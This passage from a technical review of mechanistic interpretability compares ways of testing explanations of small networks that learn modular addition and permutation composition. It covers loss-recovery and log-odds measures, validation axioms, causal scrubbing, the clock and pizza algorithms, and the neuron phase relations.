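so the network without its bypass recovers over 99.9999% of the loss. The scores without their non-key frequencies recover about 100.000004%, slightly more than everything, because their loss is below that of the full network. The replacement of 433 neurons also comes out at 100% to eight significant figures. On this measure the three are practically the same, although one of them makes the network four times worse and another makes it three times better.

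The ratio saturates because the full network's loss is so close to zero that the denominator is practically 4.73. Any altered loss that is small compared with 4.73 therefore gives a result close to 100%. The loss could rise about 200,000-fold, to 0.047, and the ratio would still be 99%. Since each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, a network with an average loss of 0.047 could get up to 6.8% of the pairs wrong, or about 870. Using the loss of 24.3 from the network without attention heads as the baseline wouldn't help, because the ratio would be even closer to 100%.

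A logarithmic scale separates these cases. One option is the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p = e^(−loss). For small losses this is nearly the same as −ln(loss). The scale suits the network because raising the right answer's score raises its log-odds by the same amount. Guessing has log-odds of −4.7 and the full network has 15.2, a distance of about 20 units. The last column gives the share of that distance that each altered network covers.

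| Network | Loss recovered | Log-odds | Share of the log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 100% | 15.2 | 100% |
| 433 neurons as polynomials | 100.000000% | 15.2 | 99.9% |
| Scores without non-key frequencies | 100.000004% | 16.4 | 106% |
| No MLP bypass | 99.999986% | 13.9 | 93% |
| Activations outside the ten directions | −11% | −5.3 | −3% |

By this measure the MLP bypass contributes 1.3 units, about 7% of the distance between guessing and the full network. That seems a fairer description than "nearly quadruples the loss" or "recovers over 99.9999%". Improvements also look smaller in log-odds. Removing the non-key frequencies cuts the loss by 70% but adds only 1.2 units. Multiplying all the network's scores by about 1.08 would lower the loss by as much without making the network any better at addition.

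Even on a logarithmic scale, the average loss depends mostly on the pairs where the right answer has the smallest lead. For example, if the right answer had log-odds of 11 on 1% of the pairs and 30 on the rest, the average loss would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, close to the actual figure, and the other 99% would contribute almost nothing to it. The margin on each pair, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, is more informative. The smallest margin shows how close the network comes to a mistake, and comparing margins before and after removing or replacing a part shows which pairs depend on it. An even stricter test is to replace a component with the least favourable values that the explanation allows, rather than the values it predicts.

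### The same tests on other networks

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, applied the restricted loss to one-layer transformers that add modulo 97. They divided the scores into the parts at the key frequencies, the parts at other frequencies, and the residual left after subtracting both. A complete transform would leave no residual, so it presumably consists of terms that don't belong to a single frequency, such as products of two different ones. The full scores had a loss of 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

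Removing the residual reduced the loss to 4.99 × 10⁻⁸, and removing the non-key frequencies as well made almost no further difference. Removing only the non-key frequencies left the loss at 1.02 × 10⁻⁷. The harm in these networks therefore comes from the residual, not the other frequencies. When Furuta and colleagues ran the same test on networks that had grokked subtraction, a closely related task, keeping only the key frequencies raised the loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71.

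As a control, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies other than the key ones, which did no harm in their network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* instead compares the largest frequencies with random ones. It ranked the 15 frequencies available modulo 31 by their size in the first layer's weights. It then kept or removed the largest ones in those weights, so the rest of the network received altered inputs, and did the same with frequencies drawn at random. The results below are test accuracies with six frequencies kept or removed, averaged over five networks. In the equalised networks, the training procedure gave every neuron in the first hidden layer an equally strong learning signal.

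| Six frequencies | Usual training | Equalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest | 86% | 69% |
| Keep random ones | 40% | 43% |
| Remove the largest | 19% | 46% |
| Remove random ones | 62% | 71% |

The largest frequencies mattered more than random ones in every network, for any number of frequencies from 2 to 14. But the others also contribute. Removing six random frequencies lowers the accuracy of a network with usual training by more than a third (though some of the random six will be among the largest), and such a network needs about ten of the 15 frequencies to get back to 100%. These networks use a much larger share of the available frequencies than the 113-number transformer, which uses five of 56.

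The same study also fitted the cosine formula to the scores. The formula explained 57% of their variance after usual training and 42% after equalised training, but when it replaced the scores, it classified every unseen pair correctly. The study cites this as a sign that the networks use the Fourier algorithm. But the formula gives the right answer by construction as long as its weights are positive, so it could be perfectly accurate and still miss half of what the network does. The frequency test is better evidence because the network still does the addition.

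*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found an even wider gap between a network and its replacement, in ReLU networks without attention. Some of these networks were trained on data with so many false answers that they never learned to generalise, and they got only 0.40% of answers right. The study extracted the phase of the main wave in each neuron's weights, which is how far the wave is shifted along the number line. Idealised networks built from these phases got 95.8% right. The study concludes that the right algorithm is already present before grokking, and that grokking then sharpens it.

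The weights seem to contain the necessary phases, since the idealised version would fail on a network with random phases. But the idealised version mispredicts about 95% of the trained network's answers. A replacement is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, and a low loss can't show that it does.

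## Checking the explanation against stated axioms

Researchers who test an explanation with fits and replacements choose for themselves which quantity to fit, which part to replace, and how small an error counts as success. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, call these choices ad hoc and propose a fixed list of conditions, or axioms, that a valid explanation must meet. They developed the list on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. A later version of the paper, retitled *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also applies the list to the network trained on addition modulo 113.

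### The four axioms

The approach treats an explanation as a program that runs alongside the network. It splits the network into consecutive parts t₁, …, tₙ and the explanation into the same number of steps h₁, …, hₙ. Each part outputs activations, while each step outputs values that a person can interpret, such as the cosine of an angle. The map α_i translates the activations after part i into the values that step i should produce, and γ_i translates such values back into activations.

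In the table, T_i(x) is what the first i parts of the network produce on input x, H_i(x) is what the first i steps of the explanation produce, R_i is the rest of the network after part i, and t(x) is the network's answer. Each condition must hold for every i on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | α_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(x) | The explanation, run from the start, predicts the translated activations |
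| 2. Component equivalence | α_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))) | One step predicts them from the network's own previous activations |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | R_i(γ_i(H_i(x))) = t(x) | The answer stays the same when the first i steps replace the first i parts |
| 4. Component replaceability | R_i(γ_i(h_i(α_{i−1}(T_{i−1}(x))))) = t(x) | The answer stays the same when one step replaces one part |

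Testing Axioms 1 and 2 requires comparing values without changing the network. Testing Axioms 3 and 4 requires putting the explanation's values into the network and running the rest of it.

In a tiny network that adds two bits modulo 2, the comparisons can succeed while the replacements fail. The network has two ReLU neurons, n₁ = ReLU(a + b) and n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is n₁ − 2n₂, and its answer is 1 if the output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose somebody explains the network by saying that the hidden layer computes the ordinary sum s = a + b and the output layer reduces s modulo 2. Let α₁ read n₁ and ignore n₂, and let γ₁ set n₁ to s and n₂ to 0.

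| Inputs | s | n₁ | n₂ | Network's answer | Answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of n₁ always equals s, and s modulo 2 always equals the answer, so Axioms 1 and 2 hold without error. Replacing the hidden layer gives the wrong answer for 1 + 1. No other linear γ₁ would fix this, because the output would still be a straight-line function of s, which can't be low at 0, high at 1 and low again at 2. The explanation puts the reduction modulo 2 in the output layer, but the network needs n₂ for it. If γ₁ could be any function, it could set n₂ to ReLU(s − 1) and pass, but it would then be computing part of the reduction itself. In the modular addition study, Palumbo and colleagues use only linear translations.

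### The checks missing from the 2023 analysis

Palumbo and colleagues compare the evidence of Nanda and colleagues with this list. They find that the curve fits resemble checks of Axiom 2 and the replacements of single parts resemble checks of Axiom 4, but nothing corresponds to Axioms 1 and 3. The 2023 tests therefore do not show whether errors build up along the chain.

To see how much this can matter, Palumbo and colleagues damaged their explanation of the logic network. Its first step reads a formula as a list of ten clauses. They replaced each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which made nearly 10% of the lists wrong. The errors for the later steps under Axioms 2 and 4 did not change, because each step there takes the network's own activations as input. Under Axiom 1, the error for the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

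The gap in the comparisons is not very serious for a chain as short as the one for modular addition. If every step satisfies Axiom 2 with error ε, the first i steps together satisfy Axiom 1 with error at most iε. Omitting Axiom 3 was more serious, because there is no such general guarantee for replacements. Palumbo and colleagues can derive one only if every part of the network is invertible and each γ_i exactly undoes α_i, and a ReLU layer is not invertible.

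### The modular addition case study

Palumbo and colleagues divide the clock algorithm into three steps.

1. Embed a and b as waves at the five key frequencies. This corresponds to the embedding matrix.
2. Use the addition identities to get the ten waves in a + b. This corresponds to the attention heads and the MLP layer's neurons.
3. Rotate back by each c, add the five cosines with equal weight, and choose the c with the highest total. This corresponds to the two final matrices.

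They fitted the linear maps α and γ on the original training pairs and ran the checks on the held-out pairs.

The axioms require exact equality, which is a problem when a step outputs real numbers. A calculated cosine of 0.70711 and a network value of 0.70709 are unequal, even if the difference is negligible. When nearby values weren't grouped, the error for Axioms 1 and 2 was 1, the worst possible result, at both of the first two steps. Step 3 avoids this problem because it outputs a whole number, and Axioms 3 and 4 avoid it because they compare only final answers.

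For step 1, Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to three decimal places. For step 2, they treated two sets of ten values as equal if step 3 gives the same answer for both, and if the last part of the network also gives the same answer for both after γ₂ translates them.

| Output compared | Method | ε for Axioms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | No rounding | 1 |
| Step 1 | Three decimal places | 0.000335 |
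| Step 2 | No grouping | 1 |
| Step 2 | One decimal place | 1 |
| Step 2 | Same consequences | 0.000335 |
| Step 3 | None needed | 0.000335 |

Axioms 3 and 4 also have an ε of 0.000335 at every step. Palumbo and colleagues give this as a single figure for the whole explanation and say it corresponds to perfect matching. The figure is above zero because they report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With no failures in n trials, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.000335 for the roughly 8,940 held-out pairs.

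### How much depends on the grouping

The perfect result for step 1, to three decimal places, is weaker evidence than it seems. The network embeds only 113 numbers, each as a point with 128 coordinates. If those points are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any set of values, whether or not the values follow a wave. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't address this problem, because those pairs are new combinations of numbers that already appear in the training pairs.

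Replacing the embedding is a much better test because γ₁ builds each number's 128 coordinates from only ten waves, which removes everything else in the embedding, including the sixth sizeable frequency. The network still gave the same answer on every held-out pair.

At step 2, matching to one decimal place is a stricter test than it sounds because all ten values have to match at once. Suppose each value is typically off by 0.1, which corresponds to an FVE of 98%. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a value rounds to the right tenth about 37% of the time, and all ten do so on about one pair in 20,000. Even with a typical error of 0.01, more than half of the pairs would fail. Nanda and colleagues found FVEs of 93% to 98% for the waves that W_L reads from the neurons, so an ε of 1 is roughly what we would expect from their fits. It confirms that the waves are inexact but adds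 little information about the size of the errors.

Grouping by consequences instead makes the comparison too lenient, because it checks only whether the values read from the neurons lead to the right answer. If the cosine and sine of each frequency were multiplied by any positive factor, every cosine would still peak at the right c, so step 3 would still choose it. The pizza algorithm scales its waves in this way, so this comparison could hardly distinguish it from the clock algorithm.

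A comparison can catch more errors when the grouping is stricter, as in the logic network, where α₂ records which of 34 neurons are strongly active. Palumbo and colleagues tested a simple account of those neurons and a more detailed one. Under Axiom 1, the simple account had an error of 31%, against 18% for the detailed account. But the simple account was slightly better as a replacement for the network's first two parts, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3%. If two activity patterns had counted as equal whenever they led to the same verdict, most of the 31% error would probably have disappeared, and with it the evidence that the simple account describes the neurons badly.

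Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by consequences removes variation that has no effect later on, but also limits how far Axioms 1 and 2 can validate what happens inside the network. They take the failure at one decimal place as a sign that the explanation does not fully capture the network's behaviour, but still conclude that the explanation satisfies the axioms. Both claims are correct, but the conclusion about the axioms depends on a definition of equality that they chose for this case.

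The replacement of step 2 doesn't depend on that choice. It uses ten exact waves in a + b to build, through γ₂, everything the last part of the network receives. That must include the 79 poorly fitted neurons. Since the answers on the held-out pairs stay the same, those neurons can't be supplying anything essential to the answer except waves in a + b.

### How coarse the steps are

How well an explanation satisfies these axioms depends on how it is divided into steps, and Palumbo and colleagues build this into their definition. The coarsest division has a single step, "add a and b modulo 113". That explanation would satisfy all four axioms perfectly, because each would require only that the network adds correctly.

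Dividing the explanation into three steps is better than treating it as one, but the second step still covers both the attention heads and the ReLU neurons, and the axioms don't test what happens between them. Nanda and colleagues' fits suggest that attention does the multiplication for frequencies 35 and 52 and the neurons do it for the other three. The explanation would pass with the same ε if these roles were swapped.

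The third step is also coarser than in the 2023 analysis, which separates the rotation by c from the final sum. Palumbo and colleagues merge these two operations because they see no natural way to split the final matrix between the rotation and the sum. They describe their axioms as a minimal set that is necessary but may not be sufficient.

If step 2 were divided further, into a separate branch for each frequency, replacing one branch at a time could hide mistakes, because the other branches might still carry enough information for the right answer. Palumbo and colleagues recognise this problem for networks with redundant branches. They sketch an axiom that covers replacing any combination of branches at once, but it is preliminary and they have no efficient way to check it.

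### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation without translating between activations and abstract values. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent for that component. If the explanation is right, performance should not drop.

Under the clock algorithm, the neurons pass on only the sum modulo 113, so their outputs for 60 + 70 and 10 + 7, which both give 17, should be interchangeable. But swapping everything the last part of the network receives would prove nothing, because the network would then give its answer for 10 + 7, and a lookup table would also pass. A more useful test would take the activations of the frequency-14 neurons from one pair, those of the frequency-35 neurons from another, and so on, using pairs with the same sum modulo 113.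 A comment under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* uses sorting programs to make the general point that scrubbing can distinguish two methods if the explanation breaks its method into several nodes.

An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* mentions Nanda and Lieberum's modular addition analysis as an example of explaining why a network has a low loss, but nobody seems to have published a scrubbing test of that explanation. The closest experiments swap activations between inputs that the explanation treats as different and check whether the answer changes as predicted. *From Groups to Rings* (2026) did this with grokked transformers trained on 11 small algebras (number systems that split into independent components). The prediction was right at least 97% of the time in every network. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* used related causal experiments to test the coset account of networks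 that compose permutations.

Causal scrubbing can accept an explanation that is wrong about how a network encodes a value, which matters for the claim about waves. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) constructed a network in which a node holds 1/x and tested the explanation that it holds x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so every swap is harmless and the wrong explanation passes. Palumbo and colleagues note that their axioms can reject it if the translations are linear, because a straight line meets the curve of 1/x in at most two points. The same problem arises with the embedding. A number's cosine and sine identify the number, but so does any other code that gives each number its own symbol, and swapping whole embeddings between equivalent inputs can't reveal which code the network uses.

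### Average and worst-case error

Scheurer and colleagues also found that a wrong explanation can pass scrubbing when the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, so that the average loss stays the same. The axioms avoid this cancellation because every failing input counts toward ε. But ε is still an average, and it doesn't measure how badly an input fails. Axioms 3 and 4 also don't measure changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. Removing the bypass around the MLP layer therefore counts as harmless under these two axioms, even though it nearly quadruples the loss.

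Palumbo and colleagues use a probability because they consider agreement on every input "much too strong" a requirement in practice. That is reasonable for their logic network, because it has far too many possible formulas to check. The addition network has only 12,769 input pairs, so an ε of 0.000335 allows for about four failures. They had already tested 70% of the pairs, and testing the other 3,830 or so would give an exact count. Even if that count were zero, the altered network's margins would still be unknown, because none of the four axioms measures them.

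## Tests that separate different mechanisms with the same output

Neither the restricted loss nor the axiom checks can reliably distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. This matters because Zhong and colleagues argue that trained networks use both. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Both networks answer every pair correctly and arrange the 59 numbers in circles in their embeddings. One has ordinary learned attention, and the other has constant attention, which adds the embeddings of a and b in fixed proportions and so can't multiply one input by the other.

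### The pizza algorithm

If attention only adds, the neurons receive the average of two points on a circle, which is the midpoint of the line between them. Its coordinates are

(cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b))/2 = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × cos(w_k(a+b)/2)
(sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b))/2 = cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × sin(w_k(a+b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. Pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have their midpoints on the same line, some on one side of the centre and some on the other. The 59 lines divide the disc into slices, which is where the name comes from.

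To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling turns half of w_k(a+b) into the whole of it, and it also brings the two ends of each line together, because directions half a turn apart become a full turn apart. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, since two of them make an absolute value and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final matrices then compare the result with each answer c, as in the clock algorithm, and each frequency contributes

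|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

The extra factor, cos(w_k(a−b)/2), is hard to avoid in a network that only adds its embeddings. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of sines and cosines of w_k a and w_k b that treats a and b alike equals this factor times a function of a + b. If a ReLU neuron has no bias, its output still scales with the factor's absolute value.

### A pair that one frequency can't add

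The three main frequencies of the constant-attention network are 17, 3 and 44. Suppose the inputs are 30 and 4. At frequency 17, 30 is 38/59 of the way round the circle and 4 is 9/59 of the way round. They are almost exactly opposite, so their midpoint is almost at the centre, and the factor is |cos(17π × 26/59)| = 0.027. For every possible answer c, the score from this frequency lies between −0.027 and 0.027, so the frequency is practically useless for this pair. Under the clock algorithm, the same frequency would give the correct answer, 34, a score of 1.

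For 30 + 4, the other two frequencies have factors of 0.53 and 0.34. With equal weights, the right answer scores 0.90 in total and the closest wrong answers, 14 and 54, score 0.82. For 17 + 17, which is also 34, all three factors are 1, and the scores are 3 and 1.94. The right answer's lead is about 14 times smaller for 30 + 4 than for 17 + 17.

The trained network partly makes up for this with three weaker circles at twice the main frequencies. On a doubled-frequency circle, the midpoint of a and b already lies at the angle w_k(a+b), so the angle needs no doubling, and the midpoint's factor is cos(w_k(a−b)). For 30 and 4, this factor is −0.999. The final matrices apply a minus sign to it, so the doubled-frequency circle supports the right answer where the main circle fails. Zhong and colleagues found that the network still gets 99.7% of pairs right without these three circles.

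"The Clock and the Pizza" also kept one circle at a time in the embedding and ran the rest of the network on it. With only its largest circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is a much better test than removing non-key frequencies from the scores, because the clock and pizza algorithms should give different results on it.

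### Two measurements

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score of an answer responds to a small change in the embedding of a and to a small change in the embedding of b. Each response is a vector, the gradient, and the measurement is the average cosine of the angle between the two:

s = average of (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|), where g_a = ∂Q/∂E_a and g_b = ∂Q/∂E_b.

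Q is the score of an answer c on inputs a and b, E_a and E_b are the embeddings, and the average runs over 100 random choices of a, b and c. A network that starts by adding the two embeddings responds identically to a change in either, so s is 1. For the clock formula at one frequency, the gradients point at the angles w_k(c−b) and w_k(c−a). The cosine of the angle between them is cos(w_k(a−b)), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

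Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of the right answers. Let L(a, b) be the score that the network gives to the correct sum of a and b. Then

q = (standard deviation of L among pairs with the same difference, averaged over differences) / (standard deviation of L over all pairs).

In a pure pizza network, L depends only on the difference, so q is 0. If L varies for reasons unrelated to the difference, q is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues consider values up to 0.4 typical of the pizza and higher values typical of the clock.

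| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The pizza formula also fits the scores of the constant-attention network far better than the clock formula does, so the case for the pizza there is strong, stronger than the case for the clock in the other network. An exact clock gives the right answer the same score on every pair, so its q would be zero divided by zero. A high q therefore shows only that the remaining variation, whatever causes it, mostly doesn't follow the difference. The other network's 33% is also further above the exact clock's average of 0 than chance would produce in a sample of 100, so part of what this network does with its inputs seems to be plain addition.

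### Networks that mix the two

Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers between these extremes. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. A rate of 1 is normal attention, where they mostly found clocks, and a rate of 0 is constant attention, where they found pizzas. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two networks, contradicting its formula and results.) As α increased, the trained networks changed from pizzas to clocks, and this change occurred at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that added width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less.

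Some networks had intermediate measurements. Zhong and colleagues think these may be hybrids that use the clock algorithm at some frequencies and the pizza algorithm at others. The main mod-113 network of Nanda and colleagues could be split similarly, since its attention heads seem to multiply waves at only two of the five key frequencies. But none of the five can be a pure pizza, because waves in a + b explain at least 93% of the variance of what W_L reads from the neurons, compared with about 81% for a pure pizza.

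The architecture doesn't determine the algorithm. After several tries with normal attention and a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. These values meet their definition of a pizza. In another network with normal attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually disappeared.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks without attention that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together. These networks generally had a very high distance irrelevance, so they would count as clocks on that measurement alone, even though they have no attention to do the multiplying. Zhong and colleagues note that one such network's scores resemble the clock pattern but don't match it, and they leave these networks for later study.

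The main results of "The Clock and the Pizza", including its distinction between clock and pizza networks, cover only networks with circular embeddings. These were 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the embeddings looked like lines or more complicated curves. The criterion for a circular embedding is strict: its four largest components must on average be 99.5% a single wave. Two frequencies of similar strength can blend in those components, so some of the excluded networks may be ordinary.

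### Whether the clock occurs at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. Part of their evidence comes from a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In each network, they compared the inputs to all neurons of one frequency across all 3,481 pairs (a, b). If attention had already computed the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b), the pairs would lie on a circle. Instead they filled a disc in both networks, as the midpoints between points on a circle do, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance.

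Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock can't occur under certain assumptions, but one of these already rules out a clock that does its multiplication in the attention layer. They assume that each neuron's input is a single wave in a plus a single wave in b, which contains no wave in a + b. The argument therefore depends on how well real neurons match that form.

The disc is good evidence that these neurons receive mostly a plain sum. It is weaker evidence that the products in attention don't matter, because a component with little variance can still have a large effect on the answer. The disc also doesn't explain why the right-answer scores of constant-attention and learned-attention networks depend so differently on a − b. A direct test would be to fix the attention proportions of a trained clock network at their averages and measure the loss. If the network still added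 correctly, it wouldn't need the products in attention.

### The dispute over permutations

The disagreement over networks that compose permutations (rearrangements) of five objects shows that ablations can do little to settle which mechanism a network uses. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks use a generalised clock algorithm. In this algorithm, the network represents each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a), uses its neurons to multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k a and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula.

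Their evidence was of the same kind as for modular addition. In the main network, the traces of two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance of the scores. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the ones that belong to those two sets. Removing the components that the algorithm predicts destroyed the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm and often helped. When the two-term fit replaced the scores, the test loss fell by 70%. (They also report that removing the other 15% of the scores left the loss unchanged, which is puzzling because it sounds like the same experiment.)

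In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues base their rival coset account on 128 networks of the same design. They found that in nearly every neuron, each input's contribution takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset. A typical neuron tests whether, for example, the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5.

1. One rearrangement moves object 1 to some place j. The neuron assigns 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the five possible values of j.
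2. The other rearrangement moves whatever is in some place j′ to place 5. The neuron assigns the same five numbers to j′ with their signs reversed.
3. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when j = j′, which is when the statement is true.

A positive output means that the statement is false. ReLU also gives zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons, for example one with opposite signs, to cover those cases. Together, the 25 such statements about an object and a place identify the combined rearrangement without any step that multiplies matrices.

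When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They then made changes to the networks that should have particular effects if their account is right. The table gives averages over the 128 networks.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 |
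| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |

All of these results agree with the coset account. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account does not predict one of them, the fall in loss with the absolute value.

But the last two results would also follow from a property unrelated to cosets. For any input x to a neuron, ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x and |x| = 2ReLU(x) − x. Each x is one number from a plus one number from b, so the −x adds only terms that depend on a alone or b alone. If the output weights make those terms cancel, reversing both signs leaves the scores unchanged, and the absolute value doubles them. Doubling the scores roughly squares a loss this small, which would bring it to about 4 × 10⁻¹² or somewhat lower, as in the table. A network that multiplied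 matrices could have the same cancellation.

An experiment by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, supports this doubt. They applied the same changes to a network that the coset account can't describe, and the results went in the same direction. They conclude that such interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

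Wu and colleagues also found that both groups were right about individual neurons. In every network they examined, each neuron's weights come from a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. The ablations couldn't distinguish the two accounts because both involve largely the same weights. Neither group explained precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer, and Wu and colleagues could not prove a useful bound on accuracy from either account. Their own more detailed account describes only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

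### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two versions of one algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

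A prime modulus has no such blocks, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate blocks of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. Modulo 59, adding 7 moves a number one place around the circle of frequency 17, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The nearest neighbours of 34 on that circle are therefore 27 and 41. On the circle of frequency 3 they are 14 and 54, the runners-up to 34 in the pizza example, and on the circle of frequency 44 they are 30 and 38. At each frequency, 34 and its neighbours on that circle score highly, but only 34 scores highly at all three.

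This account predicts how many frequencies a network uses and which ones. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a reasonable lead over the others grows no faster than the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula gives four random frequencies modulo 113 at least an even chance of producing a lead of 0.4 when each cosine has weight 1. The trained transformers use three to five. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grows roughly as the logarithm of the modulus for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. Modulo 66, where exact blocks exist, all three kinds of network tend to use frequencies that produce them.

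McCracken and colleagues' description is deliberately broad, and they compare their algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement in different ways. Any network fits the description if it uses a handful of frequencies and its neurons respond to neighbouring numbers on the corresponding circles. Idealised waves could replace the neurons in many of their networks without reducing accuracy, but that doesn't show whether attention multiplies or how the right answer's lead depends on a − b.

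Whether the explanation is unique depends on how much detail it includes. "The network adds modulo 59" is true of every accurate network, while a full list of weights is true of only one. The remainder algorithm may well be common to all the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained, and at that level the clock and the pizza are compatible. They differ in which sums a network is closest to getting wrong, and the remainder algorithm is consistent with either pattern. For example, frequency 17 contributes almost nothing to the correct answer for 30 + 4 in a pizza, but in a clock it contributes as much as it does for any other pair.

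## How the ReLU layer computes its output

The clock and pizza algorithms both rely on the ReLU neurons to turn waves in a and waves in b into waves in a + b, but none of the evidence so far shows how a trained layer does it.

### What the neuron polynomials leave open

Yip and colleagues object that both earlier analyses treat the ReLU layer as a black box. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the layer doubles angles, but only by listing its outputs for all pairs of inputs, and neither they nor Nanda and colleagues worked out the outputs from the weights. This matters because a nonlinear layer is much harder to simplify than a linear one. Ten successive linear layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, multiply into one matrix of 10,000 numbers. With a ReLU between each layer and the next, all 100,000 numbers in the ten matrices can affect the result.

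The 2023 analysis by Nanda and colleagues describes most of the neurons individually with polynomials, so calling it a "black box" is a little harsh. But they had to run the layer on every input to get the coefficients, and the polynomials don't explain why the unwanted terms cancel when W_L adds the neurons together. A better explanation would derive the cancellation from the weights.

### Amplitudes and phases

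Yip and colleagues attempted this for transformers with constant attention that add modulo 59. Their main network has 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). In most of its neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance of the input and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights.

They wrote each wave as one shifted cosine instead of a cosine plus a sine. In a neuron with main frequency k, the number a contributes approximately r cos(w_k a + φ) to the input, where r is the wave's amplitude and φ is its phase. b contributes a wave with the same r and φ, because constant attention treats the two positions alike. The neuron's weight for answer c is approximately r′ cos(w_k c + ψ), with its own amplitude r′ and phase ψ.

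When Yip and colleagues compared the phases, they found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase:

ψ ≈ 2φ (up to whole turns).

For the neurons with frequency 12, this line fits with an R² above 0.99. The poster *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, by Yip, Agrawal and Gross, lists the weights of 44 neurons, so the relation can be checked by hand. One neuron multiplies its two input coordinates by 0.530 and −1.135, and its output weight in a particular direction is 1.326. Another multiplies them by −0.493 and 1.252, which is almost a half turn from the first. Doubling the angle makes this a full turn, so the two output weights should be about equal, and the second neuron's is 1.322. A third neuron, with input weights of 1.143 and 0.435, is about a quarter turn from the first. Doubling makes this a half turn, so its output weight should have the opposite sign,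 and it is −1.162.

### From a sum to an integral

With the phase relation, one can add up the neurons without running them.

1. Attention averages the contributions of a and b. As in the pizza algorithm, the average splits into a factor for the difference and a factor for the sum:
   r (cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ))/2 = r cos(w_k(a−b)/2) cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).
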